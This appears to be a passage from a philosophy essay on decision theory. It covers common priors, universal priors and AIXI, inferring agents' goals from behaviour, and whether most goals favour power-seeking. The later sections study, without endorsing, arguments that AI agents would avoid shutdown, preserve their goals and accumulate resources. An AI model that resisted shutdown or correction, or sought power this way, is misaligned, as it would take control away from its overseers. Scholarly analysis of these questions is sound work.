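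Aumann defends the premise by arguing that people's beliefs should differ only because their information differs. Economists call this the Harsanyi doctrine, after John Harsanyi. It amounts to a uniqueness thesis about priors, so anyone who finds permissivism plausible will reject it. Savage's theorem gives each person a set of probabilities but doesn't require different people's probabilities to match. The economist Faruk Gul added that a prior is supposed to describe Ruth's and Sam's beliefs before either had any information, and there may never have been such a time.

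The premise does have testable consequences. A ticket that pays £1 if it rains is worth 50p to Ruth and only 25p to the Sam who started with a different prior, so he would happily sell it to her for 37p. If they shared a prior and cared only about money, his willingness to sell at that price would give her evidence about the weather, and Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that rational people in this position have nothing to gain from such bets. Real people bet and trade shares constantly. Some of them do it for fun or because they need cash, but they trade so much that it is hard to believe everybody is rational and shares one prior.

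### Enough evidence to bring people together

A long run of shared evidence may bring people with different priors closer to agreement. The two people who follow Carnap's rules put the chance of rain at 0.31 and 0.404 after 98 days. If 300 of the first 980 days are wet, their estimates will be about 0.307 and 0.324.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962. If two people see the same stream of evidence, update by Bayes' rule, and assign zero probability to exactly the same events, then each is certain that their probabilities for the entire future will become arbitrarily close.

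The condition about zero probabilities is much stronger than it sounds, because it also covers events that no finite number of observations can settle. Suppose Ruth is sure that each day has a 0.3 chance of rain, independently of the others, and Sam is sure that the chance is 0.6. Both think that any finite sequence of wet and dry days could happen. But Ruth is certain that, in the long run, 30 per cent of days will be wet, and Sam gives this a probability of zero. No amount of evidence will bring them closer. Carnap's two learners meet the condition because neither rules out any range of values for the chance of rain.

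The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes. Someone who uses Carnap's rule with a λ of 10,000 still puts the chance of rain at about 0.48 after the same 980 days. However much evidence two people have shared, some pair of priors that meets the condition would still leave their beliefs far apart. Knowing that they will eventually agree is therefore not enough to predict what they will do tomorrow.

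### Universal priors

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis and more weight to simpler ones. A hypothesis is simpler if a shorter program can generate its predictions. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, so a hypothesis that needs 10 more bits gets about a thousandth as much. No real agent can calculate this prior exactly, but it might still be the ideal that rational agents should approximate. It also meets the condition for merging with the truth if a program could compute the true chances.

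The length of a program depends on its language, and therefore on the choice of reference machine, the imaginary computer that runs it. "It rains every day" might need only a few bits in one language and hundreds in another. An interpreter lets a program written for one machine run on another, so lengths never differ by more than the length of the interpreter. But with a 100-bit interpreter, the weights can still differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Some machines look more natural than others, but nobody has found a principle of rationality that selects one.

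A bad choice of machine does no lasting harm to an agent that only watches and forecasts. If the agent forecasts a sequence of wet and dry days, we can measure its error by adding up the squared differences between its forecasts and the true chances. According to a theorem of Solomonoff's, the expected total over all time is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true chances. A badly chosen machine that adds 100 bits to this length raises the limit by about 35. That could mean many bad forecasts, but the forecasts still eventually approach the true chances.

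For an agent that acts, the choice of reference machine can matter permanently. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI picks the act with the highest expected reward under a universal prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI follow it as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above an arbitrarily small minimum. They choose a reference machine on which the shortest programs describe worlds where any departure from the policy ends all future reward.

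Suppose A has a prior like this, and the policy is to carry an umbrella every day. A gives some weight to every computable pattern of weather, and after a few years in a desert A forecasts the weather very well. A still carries the umbrella, because A thinks a single day without it would probably ruin everything. A could find out that this is false only by leaving the umbrella at home, which A never does.

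## Can an agent's goals and beliefs be worked out from its behaviour?

Someone who watches A carry an umbrella through the desert every day can't tell why A does it. A may believe that a day without it would ruin everything, or may like the shade. The observer could ask, but people sometimes answer wrongly or dishonestly, and animals can't answer.

An agent has goals, a policy and a world model. A utility function can represent the goals, and the world model represents how the environment responds to the agent's actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) arranges these three in a triangle. Given enough assumptions, an observer who knows any two of them can work out the third.

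| What the observer has | What the observer works out | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and world model | Policy | Planning |
| Policy and world model | Goals | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Policy and goals | World model | The procedure of Richens and colleagues |

The first section used planning to get A's best policy from A's utilities and the reliability of the forecast. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from observed behaviour to a reward function (a utility function that scores each step as the agent takes it) under which that behaviour is at least roughly optimal. Suppose A carries the umbrella after a "wet" forecast, when the chance of rain is 0.64, and leaves it after a "dry" one, when the chance is 0.1. If carrying it is equally annoying in all weather, it must be between 0.1 and 0.64 times as bad as a soaking. With more finely graded forecasts, the observer could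 narrow the ratio to 0.2.

The observer still couldn't distinguish costs of 2 and 10 from costs of 1 and 5, but this doesn't matter, because both pairs lead to the same choices everywhere. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) finds a similar limit for rewards that depend on what has already happened, such as a reward for coffee only after a walk. Its algorithm narrows the reward function down only to a class of equivalent ones.

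### Extracting a world model

Suppose A owns an automatic umbrella with a faulty button that works on 70 per cent of presses. To find out whether A knows this, an observer offers A a prize for getting the umbrella to open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times in ten presses. A has to say in advance which result to aim for.

If *r* is 6, the umbrella has a 0.65 probability of opening more than 6 times, so A should choose "more than *r*". If *r* is 7, it has a 0.62 probability of opening at most 7 times, so A should switch to "at most *r*". An observer who sees A switch between 6 and 7 can conclude that the button's chance of working is between about 0.64 and 0.74. With 100 presses, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

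Richens and colleagues prove that either-or goals like these reveal the chance of every possible result of every action. Their environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the chances never change. The agent always sees which state it is in and does not choose at random. It need not satisfy Savage's conditions, but it must be competent. For every goal with up to *n* stages, its probability of success must be at least 1 − *f* times the highest possible, where *f* is its failure rate. If the true chance of some result is *p*, the observer's estimate is then wrong by at most

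√(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *f*))).

For the button, with a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of up to 101 stages, this is about 0.07. For any failure rate below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate world model if it can meet this standard on very long goals. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate results, nothing about the chances can be extracted from its policy, even if it is optimal.

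They also tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the chances with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

These are the real chances, which may differ from what the agent believes, because the theorem measures competence by success in the real world. If we assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible by its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, true or false. But the observer must then be sure that A wants only the prize. Suppose A enjoys winning twice as much when the umbrella opens often. A will switch between 7 and 8, and the observer will conclude that A believes the button's chance of working is between 0.74 and 0.84, although A knows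 it is 0.7.

### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by acting partly at random if its failure rate is below one half. This isn't obvious, because some randomised programs can test whether a number is prime with much less mathematics than the best non-random ones need. The proof breaks down at one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two incompatible goals is always at least half as successful as the best agent, and its choices reveal nothing about its environment. The guarantee is also somewhat looser than for agents that don't randomise.

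For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes found a simpler set of questions. Suppose A can choose to win either if the umbrella opens *k* times in a row or if it fails once. The probability of three openings in a row is 0.34, of four is 0.24, and of a single failure is 0.3. A therefore chooses the openings when *k* = 3 and the failure when *k* = 4, which puts the chance of the button working between 0.68 and 0.72.

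Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that can't see which state they are in, and admits that this is counterintuitive. Someone who presses the button blindfolded never finds out whether the umbrella opened, but still has to know how reliably the button opens it in order to choose the better goal. The result depends on defining success by what really happens, so an agent whose goals concerned only what it could observe would not need this knowledge. The result might also fail if the agent had to hurry, because the proof relies on an agent that moves at random until it reaches the right state.

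### One known goal in a new setting

Observers can't usually set an agent hundreds of designed goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an observer who knows the agent's single goal, assumes it acts optimally, and has seen the effects of all its decisions in one environment. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and its world model correctly predicts how each affects the patients it has seen. Doctors then want to use it for patients taking a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. The table gives each treatment's success rate under two world models that both fit everything the observer has seen.

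| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either world model | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| Patients on the drug, one world model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| Patients on the drug, the other world model | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

The models give different predictions for patients whose blood pressure was not already at that level, because nobody has seen how the treatments work on these patients once the drug has changed their blood pressure. The observer therefore can't predict which treatment the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues work out exactly when an observer can rule out a decision in a new setting. This is generally easier if the new condition was already common in the old setting.

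### Utilities and probabilities that trade off

An observer who has only A's policy can work out less about A's goals and beliefs. The table compares A's original figures with those of someone who thinks rain is twice as likely, minds it half as much, and finds an umbrella much more annoying in sunshine.

| | A | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Cost of a soaking | 10 | 5 |
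| Cost of carrying in rain | 2 | 1 |
| Cost of carrying in sunshine | 2 | 3.5 |
| Expected cost of leaving | 3 | 3 |
| Expected cost of carrying | 2 | 2 |

To construct the alternative, we double the probability of rain and halve every cost that A would bear in rain. The probability of sunshine falls from 0.7 to 0.4, so we multiply every cost in sunshine by 1.75. The same method works for any probability of rain strictly between 0 and 1, and for any other available act, such as taking a taxi.

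More evidence doesn't help distinguish A from the alternative if both interpret it the same way. After the "dry" forecast from the first section, A's chance of rain falls to 0.1 and the alternative's falls to 0.28. The expected costs of carrying and leaving are now 2 and 1 for A, and 2.8 and 1.4 for the alternative, so both leave the umbrella at home. A bet on the weather doesn't help either if the alternative values money less in rain and more in sunshine, in the same proportions as the costs. Both will then pay up to 30p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains.

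Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Savage's theorem yields a single set of probabilities because it treats each outcome as equally good in every state of the world. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the probabilities depend on which outcomes we treat this way. In a simple version of their two-currency example, a pound buys $1 in one state and $2 in another, and someone is indifferent between a ticket that pays £1 in the first state and one that pays £1 in the second. If a pound is worth the same to them in both states, they think the states equally likely. If a dollar is worth the same in both, they must think the first state twice as likely, because they are trading $1 there against $2 in the other.

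An observer could tell A from the alternative if both came to believe that the chance of rain was 0.4. A would then carry the umbrella, since its threshold is 0.2, but the alternative would not, since its threshold is about 0.47. To run this test, however, the observer would need a way to learn their beliefs other than by watching their behaviour.

### Adding unknown rationality

All these methods require the observer to know something about how well the agent chooses. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes the behaviour is roughly optimal. Bayesian inverse planning, a related method described in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), allows for a planner with limited abilities. Real people also forget things, misjudge risks and put off decisions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) consider an observer who doesn't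 know how rational the agent is.

They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into a policy, so it includes all the agent's skill and biases. The observer already knows the environment and the agent's entire policy, so would learn nothing more by watching for longer.

Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. This is because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy fits any reward function. An observer can therefore explain any behaviour by adjusting the agent's rationality, as Zambrano's observer could by adjusting its beliefs. Here are five explanations of why A carries the umbrella after a "wet" forecast and leaves it after a "dry" one.

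| What A wants | How A plans |
|---|---|
| To stay dry and avoid carrying an umbrella needlessly | Sensibly, with some mistakes |
| Nothing | Follows the forecast automatically |
| To follow the forecast, for its own sake | Takes the act with the highest immediate reward |
| Not to follow the forecast | Takes the act with the lowest immediate reward |
| To get soaked and to be burdened with umbrellas | Exactly as in the first row, but against A's own wishes |

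Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three explanations degenerate. The last reverses both the reward function and the planner of the first. The reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same.

A machine trying to help A would need to know which explanation is right. Under the first, it should remind A to take the umbrella, and under the last, it should hide the umbrella on rainy days. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the machine does, under some reward function compatible with A's behaviour it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

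### Is the simplest explanation the right one?

Scientists also face many explanations that fit the same data and tend to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs its planner and reward function. Any such program can be used to generate A's policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. A degenerate explanation needs only that shortest policy program and a brief addition, such as a reward function that is always zero. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the degenerate ones. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, since it adds only two minus signs.

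As with Solomonoff's prior, the lengths depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their theorem to languages that can express these additions briefly.

They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because a sensible account of a person has to specify the size of every bias. In an experiment they cite, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate explanations leave out such details because they imply that A either never makes a mistake or always makes the worst one available.

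This part of the argument doesn't rule out that the shortest program for A's policy itself combines A's real goals with A's real way of planning. A degenerate explanation would then have to contain the sensible one and add something to it, so the sensible one would be simpler, however complicated A's biases were. Even a ten-bit difference would make the sensible explanation about a thousand times more probable under a prior like Solomonoff's.

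However, we have little reason to expect the shortest program for a person's behaviour to divide neatly into a planner and a reward function, since brains may not be organised that way. The gap also does little to rule out the reversed explanation, because describing A as maximising utilities is not noticeably shorter or longer than describing A as minimising costs. To decide that a soaking is bad for A, we have to assume that A is, on the whole, trying to avoid what is bad for A. This assumption about A's rationality is very weak, but it doesn't follow from A's behaviour or from a preference for simple explanations.

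### Learning how people make mistakes

Researchers have mostly responded by adding assumptions about the planner. A common one, which predates Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better acts more often but not always. In the usual version, the odds of choosing one act over another rise exponentially with the difference in expected utility. If A's expected costs are 2 for carrying the umbrella and 3 for leaving it, A would carry it on about 73 per cent of days. An observer who assumes this rule can infer the difference in cost from the 73 per cent.

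This goes wrong when the mistakes aren't random. If A always forgets the umbrella in the Monday rush, the observer will conclude that A minds the rain less than A does. Owain Evans and co-authors had already built models that infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, but their observer has to know which biases to look for.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behaviour alone is not enough and learns the connection between rewards and behaviour from cases where the rewards are known. Similarly, an observer could ask hundreds of people to cross a city without getting wet, record their mistakes, and use the pattern to interpret A's behaviour. This seems the most promising answer so far, because it replaces a guess about human planning with data. It still assumes that A makes the same kinds of mistakes as the people in the training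 data, and that those people wanted what the observer thought they did.

People's statements about themselves are useful evidence too. If A comes home soaked and says that leaving the umbrella was stupid, most listeners will conclude that A dislikes getting wet. But speaking is also behaviour, so a planner that automatically produces all of A's acts will produce that remark as well. The remark therefore rules out the degenerate explanations only if we assume that A is sincere.

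Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, because they partly define what counts as rational. They infer that people share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. But the agreement is far from complete. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which answers to Allais's choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

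### The principle of charity

Philosophers had met a similar problem in the study of language. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter among speakers of an unknown language. To know what a sentence means, the interpreter needs to know what the speakers believe, but the best evidence of what they believe is what they say. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argues that the interpreter must work out meanings and beliefs together, and takes as his model decision theory, which derives probabilities and utilities together from choices.

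Davidson's interpreter starts by assuming that the speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right about their surroundings, which philosophers call the principle of charity. If the speakers all use a certain word when it starts to rain, the interpreter should take it to mean "rain" rather than suppose that it means "snow" and that they are all wrong about the weather.

David Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, wants and means. He proposed looking for beliefs and desires that make sense of Karl's behaviour and that a person with Karl's history could reasonably have. Lewis applied the second requirement, known as charity, to desires as well as beliefs. On his view, we should assume that people want a long life, rather than that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live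 for an even number of weeks.

According to Elliott, in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Lewis held that a person's choices and sensory evidence are never enough to determine their beliefs and desires, even if Savage's theorem may seem to show otherwise. Elliott thinks Lewis was right. Hattiangadi and Stefansson argue that nobody can use the existing representation theorems to defend the possibility of working out a person's beliefs and desires in this way.

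Daniel Dennett extended the approach to animals and machines. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. An observer can work out what the bear ought to believe and want, given its senses and needs, and then predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires roughly means being reliably predictable in this way.

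All three philosophers could reply to Armstrong and Mindermann that attributing a desire to someone already involves treating them as fairly rational. On this view, if A always acts against a supposed wish to get soaked, then A has no such wish, and the reversed explanation is a misuse of the word "want". Charity also counts against the alternative explanation, in which A puts the chance of rain at 0.6. If it rains on 30 per cent of days and A has lived there for years, a charitable observer will assume that A's figure is close to 0.3.

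This is a good account of what people mean by "belief" and "desire", but for an observer it largely restates the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs premises about what people want and how well they plan, and the principle of charity is one such premise. Davidson, Lewis and Dennett give a reason to think that nobody could interpret an agent without a premise of this kind, but they don't give a formula for how much irrationality to allow. A charitable observer might decide that the commuter who kept leaving an umbrella by the door enjoys the rain, trusted a bad forecast or is forgetful. Most people would choose forgetfulness because of what they already know about commuters.

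If two interpretations are equally charitable, an interpretationist can say there is no fact about which is correct. That may be true, but a machine trying to help the commuter would still have to decide whether to remind them about the umbrella.

Charity also gives less guidance about agents unlike people. We can guess what a bear wants because we know what bears need to survive. A computer program has no comparable needs, so an observer would have to know how its designers trained it before deciding what it would reasonably want.

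## Do most goals call for the same means?

A computer program has no bodily needs from which an observer could guess its final goals, but the observer may still be able to guess what it will want as a means to them. Money and survival are useful to people with very different ambitions. If the same means suit nearly every capable agent, we can predict part of an agent's behaviour without knowing its final goals.

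In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless somebody deliberately counteracted them. Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, in the same paper as the orthogonality thesis. He argues that some instrumental goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because an agent can have a reason to do something without feeling an urge to, as when people file tax returns. He expects the thesis to be most useful for predicting very intelligent agents, since they are more likely to notice what would help them.

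Bostrom's thesis is that most goals favour certain kinds of behaviour. This is compatible with Zambrano's theorem and the history construction, which show that every behaviour is optimal for some combination of wants and beliefs. To test the thesis, we need to define "most".

### Two doors

Suppose an agent has to go through one of two doors. The narrow door leads to a single outcome. The wide door leads to a room where the agent can choose any of three other outcomes. An observer knows the layout, and knows that the agent knows it too, but has no idea which outcomes the agent likes.

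If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the favourite is behind the wide door with probability 3/4. The agent can pick it there, so the wide door is better with probability 3/4. The calculation assumes only that there are no ties and that the observer's probabilities are symmetric, meaning they stay the same if we swap the outcomes.

Now suppose that chance picks among the three outcomes behind the wide door, each with probability 1/3. That door is then worth the average of their utilities. If all four utilities are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the single outcome beats this average half the time, so the agent is equally likely to prefer either door. Having more outcomes behind a door makes the agent more likely to choose it only if the agent can control which one it gets.

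The 1/2 figure also depends more on what the agents' preferences are like. If each agent wants just one of the four outcomes and doesn't care about the rest, the wide door is better with probability 3/4 even when chance picks. If each agent dislikes just one outcome and finds the rest equally good, the probability is 1/4.

An umbrella is like the wide door, except that it has to be carried. Suppose it is certain to rain and we know nothing about a stranger's tastes. A stranger who takes an umbrella can stay dry or get wet, while one who leaves it can only get wet. If strangers care only about whether they get wet, taking the umbrella is never worse than leaving it, and it is better for anyone who prefers to be dry. But if they may also care about carrying it, there are three outcomes to consider: dry with an umbrella, wet with an umbrella, and wet without one. If each is equally likely to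 be the stranger's favourite, the stranger takes the umbrella with probability 2/3.

### A mathematical definition of power

In 2021 Alexander Turner and four co-authors proved a general theorem of this kind. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a simplified account of it. The agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each one, with a discount factor of γ. The power of a state *s* is

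(1 − γ) ÷ γ × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward in *s* itself. The average runs over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probabilities. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because power concerns what the agent can do next, and the fraction keeps the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

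Suppose our agent stays forever in whichever outcome it reaches, and that rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Just inside the narrow door, the agent's power is 0.5, the average value of one reward. Just inside the wide door, it is 0.75, the average value of the best of three. With nine outcomes to choose from, it would be 0.9.

The theorem compares two states where the futures available from one include a relabelled copy of all the futures available from the other. The state with more futures then has at least as much power for "most" reward functions. Here "most" means that if you reshuffle any set of rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many arrangements favour the state with more futures as favour the other. For example, if the rewards for our four outcomes are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 arrangements, and in 18 of them the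 4 is behind the wide door. Turner and his co-authors also prove a similar result about which move is optimal, provided that no third move leads to either set of states.

In an example from Turner and his co-authors, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. Shutdown is a single state that the agent never leaves. Each room also contains such a state, so entering a room is optimal for most reward functions. They infer that agents like this would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that agents that care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but their theorems don't establish this.

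The theorems assume that the agent acts optimally in an environment with finitely many states, that its rewards depend only on the state it is in, and that it discounts later rewards at a fixed rate. They also count every reshuffling of the rewards equally, which is an assumption about how goals are distributed.

### Useful things and things worth pursuing

Bostrom infers that agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would be useful to have. Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail. Thorstad also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what agents are likely to pursue. He adds that most people who want money wouldn't rob a bank even if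 they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

Some of Gallow's colleagues suggested that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligent agent much less. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says its costs are low is assuming something about its desires.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a value to every possible world, meaning a complete history of everything. His first proposition is that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour one act and infinitely many favour the other. For example, if Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing new technology would delay the delivery. Gallow acknowledges that this doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, which is about what is likely.

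Gallow therefore supposes that Sia's desires are random, meaning that they meet three conditions. The value the observer expects Sia to place on a world is the same for every world. Sia's actual value for a world is as likely to be a given distance above that expectation as the same distance below it. Learning how much Sia values some worlds gives no evidence about how much it values others. Gallow proves that, under these conditions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. The 1/2 figure for the two doors when chance picks is an example.

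With three or more acts, the probabilities can be unequal. Suppose the values also follow the same bell curve for every world. The expected utility of an act that could lead to many different worlds averages many values, so it is rarely very high or very low. An act with a certain outcome is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst of the three. If Sia chooses between a certain outcome and two lotteries, each with three equally likely outcomes of its own, it picks the certain outcome about 38 per cent of the time and each lottery about 31 per cent. This is the first of three biases that Gallow finds. It is limited, because even without assuming the bell curve, Sia has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing each of three acts, and at least a 12.5 per cent chance of choosing each of four.

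The second bias is towards acts that leave more choices for later. Suppose a different prize is available each day for ten days, and Sia can take the day's prize and stop or wait for the next one. If each prize is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, Sia waits on the first day with probability 9/10.

The third bias is towards Sia keeping its desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and then choose between a hat and a scarf, or change them so that it will choose the hat. Keeping them lets it pick the better of two possible worlds, while changing them leaves only one. If each of the three worlds is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

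Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking. A bias towards acts that leave more choices open can even favour danger. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. With ten rounds available, ten of the eleven possible plans begin with roulette. Gallow also thinks that killing all humans might leave Sia with fewer choices, because other agents tend to force more decisions. Even when a bias makes an act more likely, the act may still be improbable. People asked to pick a number up to a billion hardly ever choose 500,000,000, though they choose it more often than 456,034.

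### Outcomes that resemble each other

Gallow posted a draft of the paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, and readers raised two objections that bear directly on these results.

One reader pointed out that if we treat a whole plan as a single act, we can't tell from the result about pairs of acts which first move to expect. In the example of the two doors, there are four plans: go through the narrow door, or go through the wide door and take one of three outcomes. For any two of these plans, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, but three of the four begin with the wide door. Earlier in the exchange, Gallow had said that Sia is somewhat biased towards plans to gain power, because there are more of them, and somewhat biased against them, because they leave more to chance. He didn't know which bias would be stronger.

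The reader then described a world in which neither bias applies. A thousand numbers describe the world's state, and at each of a million steps the agent can change one of them by 0.01. The agent can instead spend its first step developing better technology, after which each step changes a number by 0.1. The technology doesn't increase the number of acts available, and nothing happens by chance. The reader still expected most agents to develop the technology first.

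Whether most goals call for the same means depends on whether agents value similar worlds similarly. If every possible history has its own independent value, the technology is no more likely than anything else to be the best first move. But another reader objects that we should expect agents to value similar worlds similarly. In that case, an agent that can reach very different worlds has a better chance of finding one it likes much more.

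Suppose one shop sells three umbrellas in almost identical shades of blue, and another sells a taxi ride, a raincoat and a sunhat. If we don't know a customer's tastes, and the values they place on the six items are independent, they are equally likely to prefer either shop. But hardly anyone cares about the shade, so the three umbrellas are in effect one option against three, and the customer prefers the second shop with probability 3/4.

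This weakens Gallow's negative conclusion about resources and technology, which are useful largely because they let an agent bring about a wider variety of things. It doesn't restore Bostrom's conclusion in general, because similarity between outcomes can also lower the probabilities. If the three outcomes behind the wide door are nearly identical, the probability of choosing it falls from 3/4 to about 1/2. An observer therefore needs to know which differences the agent cares about, as in Broome's example of the traveller Maurice and his two ways of staying at home.

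Thorstad uses similar reasoning against the theorem of Turner and his co-authors. He imagines adding Dreamland to the agent's environment, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going in. Thorstad sees two possible responses. If the conclusion is right, we could make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting as much the same, counting states is a bad way to predict behaviour, and the theorem no longer supports the prediction that agents avoid shutdown.

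A defender of the theorem can accept the second response and count only differences that agents might plausibly care about. Dreamland then offers little more than shutdown, while staying active in the real world offers a great deal. This seems a better argument for shutdown avoidance than the original, but it relies on a premise about goals that the reshuffling was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Can we rank situations by power?

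*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) looks for predictions that require less information about how goals are distributed. In its model, an agent maximises expected utility in a finite sequence of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. Tarsney assumes that the agent's utility function is drawn from a symmetric distribution, that every range of utilities has a positive probability, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. The utilities need not be independent or follow any particular curve.

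In each situation, the agent can bring about any of a set of lotteries. Tarsney measures power by comparing these sets in four ways. He calls a relation weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful situation as the other, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

| The more powerful situation offers | Type of convergence |
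|---|---|
| Every lottery in the other situation, and more | Strict |
| Every lottery in the other situation, with room to improve in every direction | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of the other situation's lotteries, and more | Weak |
| A relabelled copy, with room to improve in every direction | Strict |

Only the second row gives certainty. Suppose one situation gives each of three outcomes a 1/3 chance, while another lets the agent raise the chance of any one of them to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. Any agent that isn't wholly indifferent prefers the new situation, whatever it wants, because it can make its favourite outcome more likely. Weak convergence guarantees much less, because the extra lotteries may appeal only to agents who would have chosen the situation that offers them anyway.

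Gallow complained that on some definitions, power is useful in the same uninteresting way as free birthday candles. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary, but points out that they also imply that an agent will accept some small chance of a bad outcome to get more power in the sense of the second row.

He also thinks these results partly support Bostrom's examples. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, which we can treat as roughly the same as being destroyed, so survival adds options without removing any. Free information doesn't remove options either, since the agent can always ignore it. The case for money or energy is weaker because it assumes that they help with every possible goal.

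But no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is at least as likely to choose. Tarsney's proof uses a pair like the following, with four possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/6. The table gives the best expected utility for two kinds of agent.

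| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes one outcome (utility 0) and likes the rest (utility 1) | 1 | 0.83 |
| Agent that likes one outcome (utility 1) and dislikes the rest (utility 0) | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. Both kinds can arise from symmetric distributions, so the observer has to know which kind is more common. Tarsney's conditions exclude these exact distributions but allow others as close to them as we like.

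Tarsney thinks an agent's behaviour is easier to predict if it has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Every kind of agent in his model finds such power attractive, but whether an agent will try for it depends on what it can expect otherwise. Suppose success brings the best outcome, with a utility of 1, and failure brings the worst, with a utility of 0. An agent that otherwise expects a utility of 0.5 should try if its chance of success is above 50 per cent, but one that otherwise expects 0.95 needs a chance above 95 per cent. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict relatively little if many agents share the world and none can hope for much control.

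Power in this sense also need not come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings anyone suggests. Each friend then has absolute power over the toppings. Agents have reason to compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

### More resources rather than fewer

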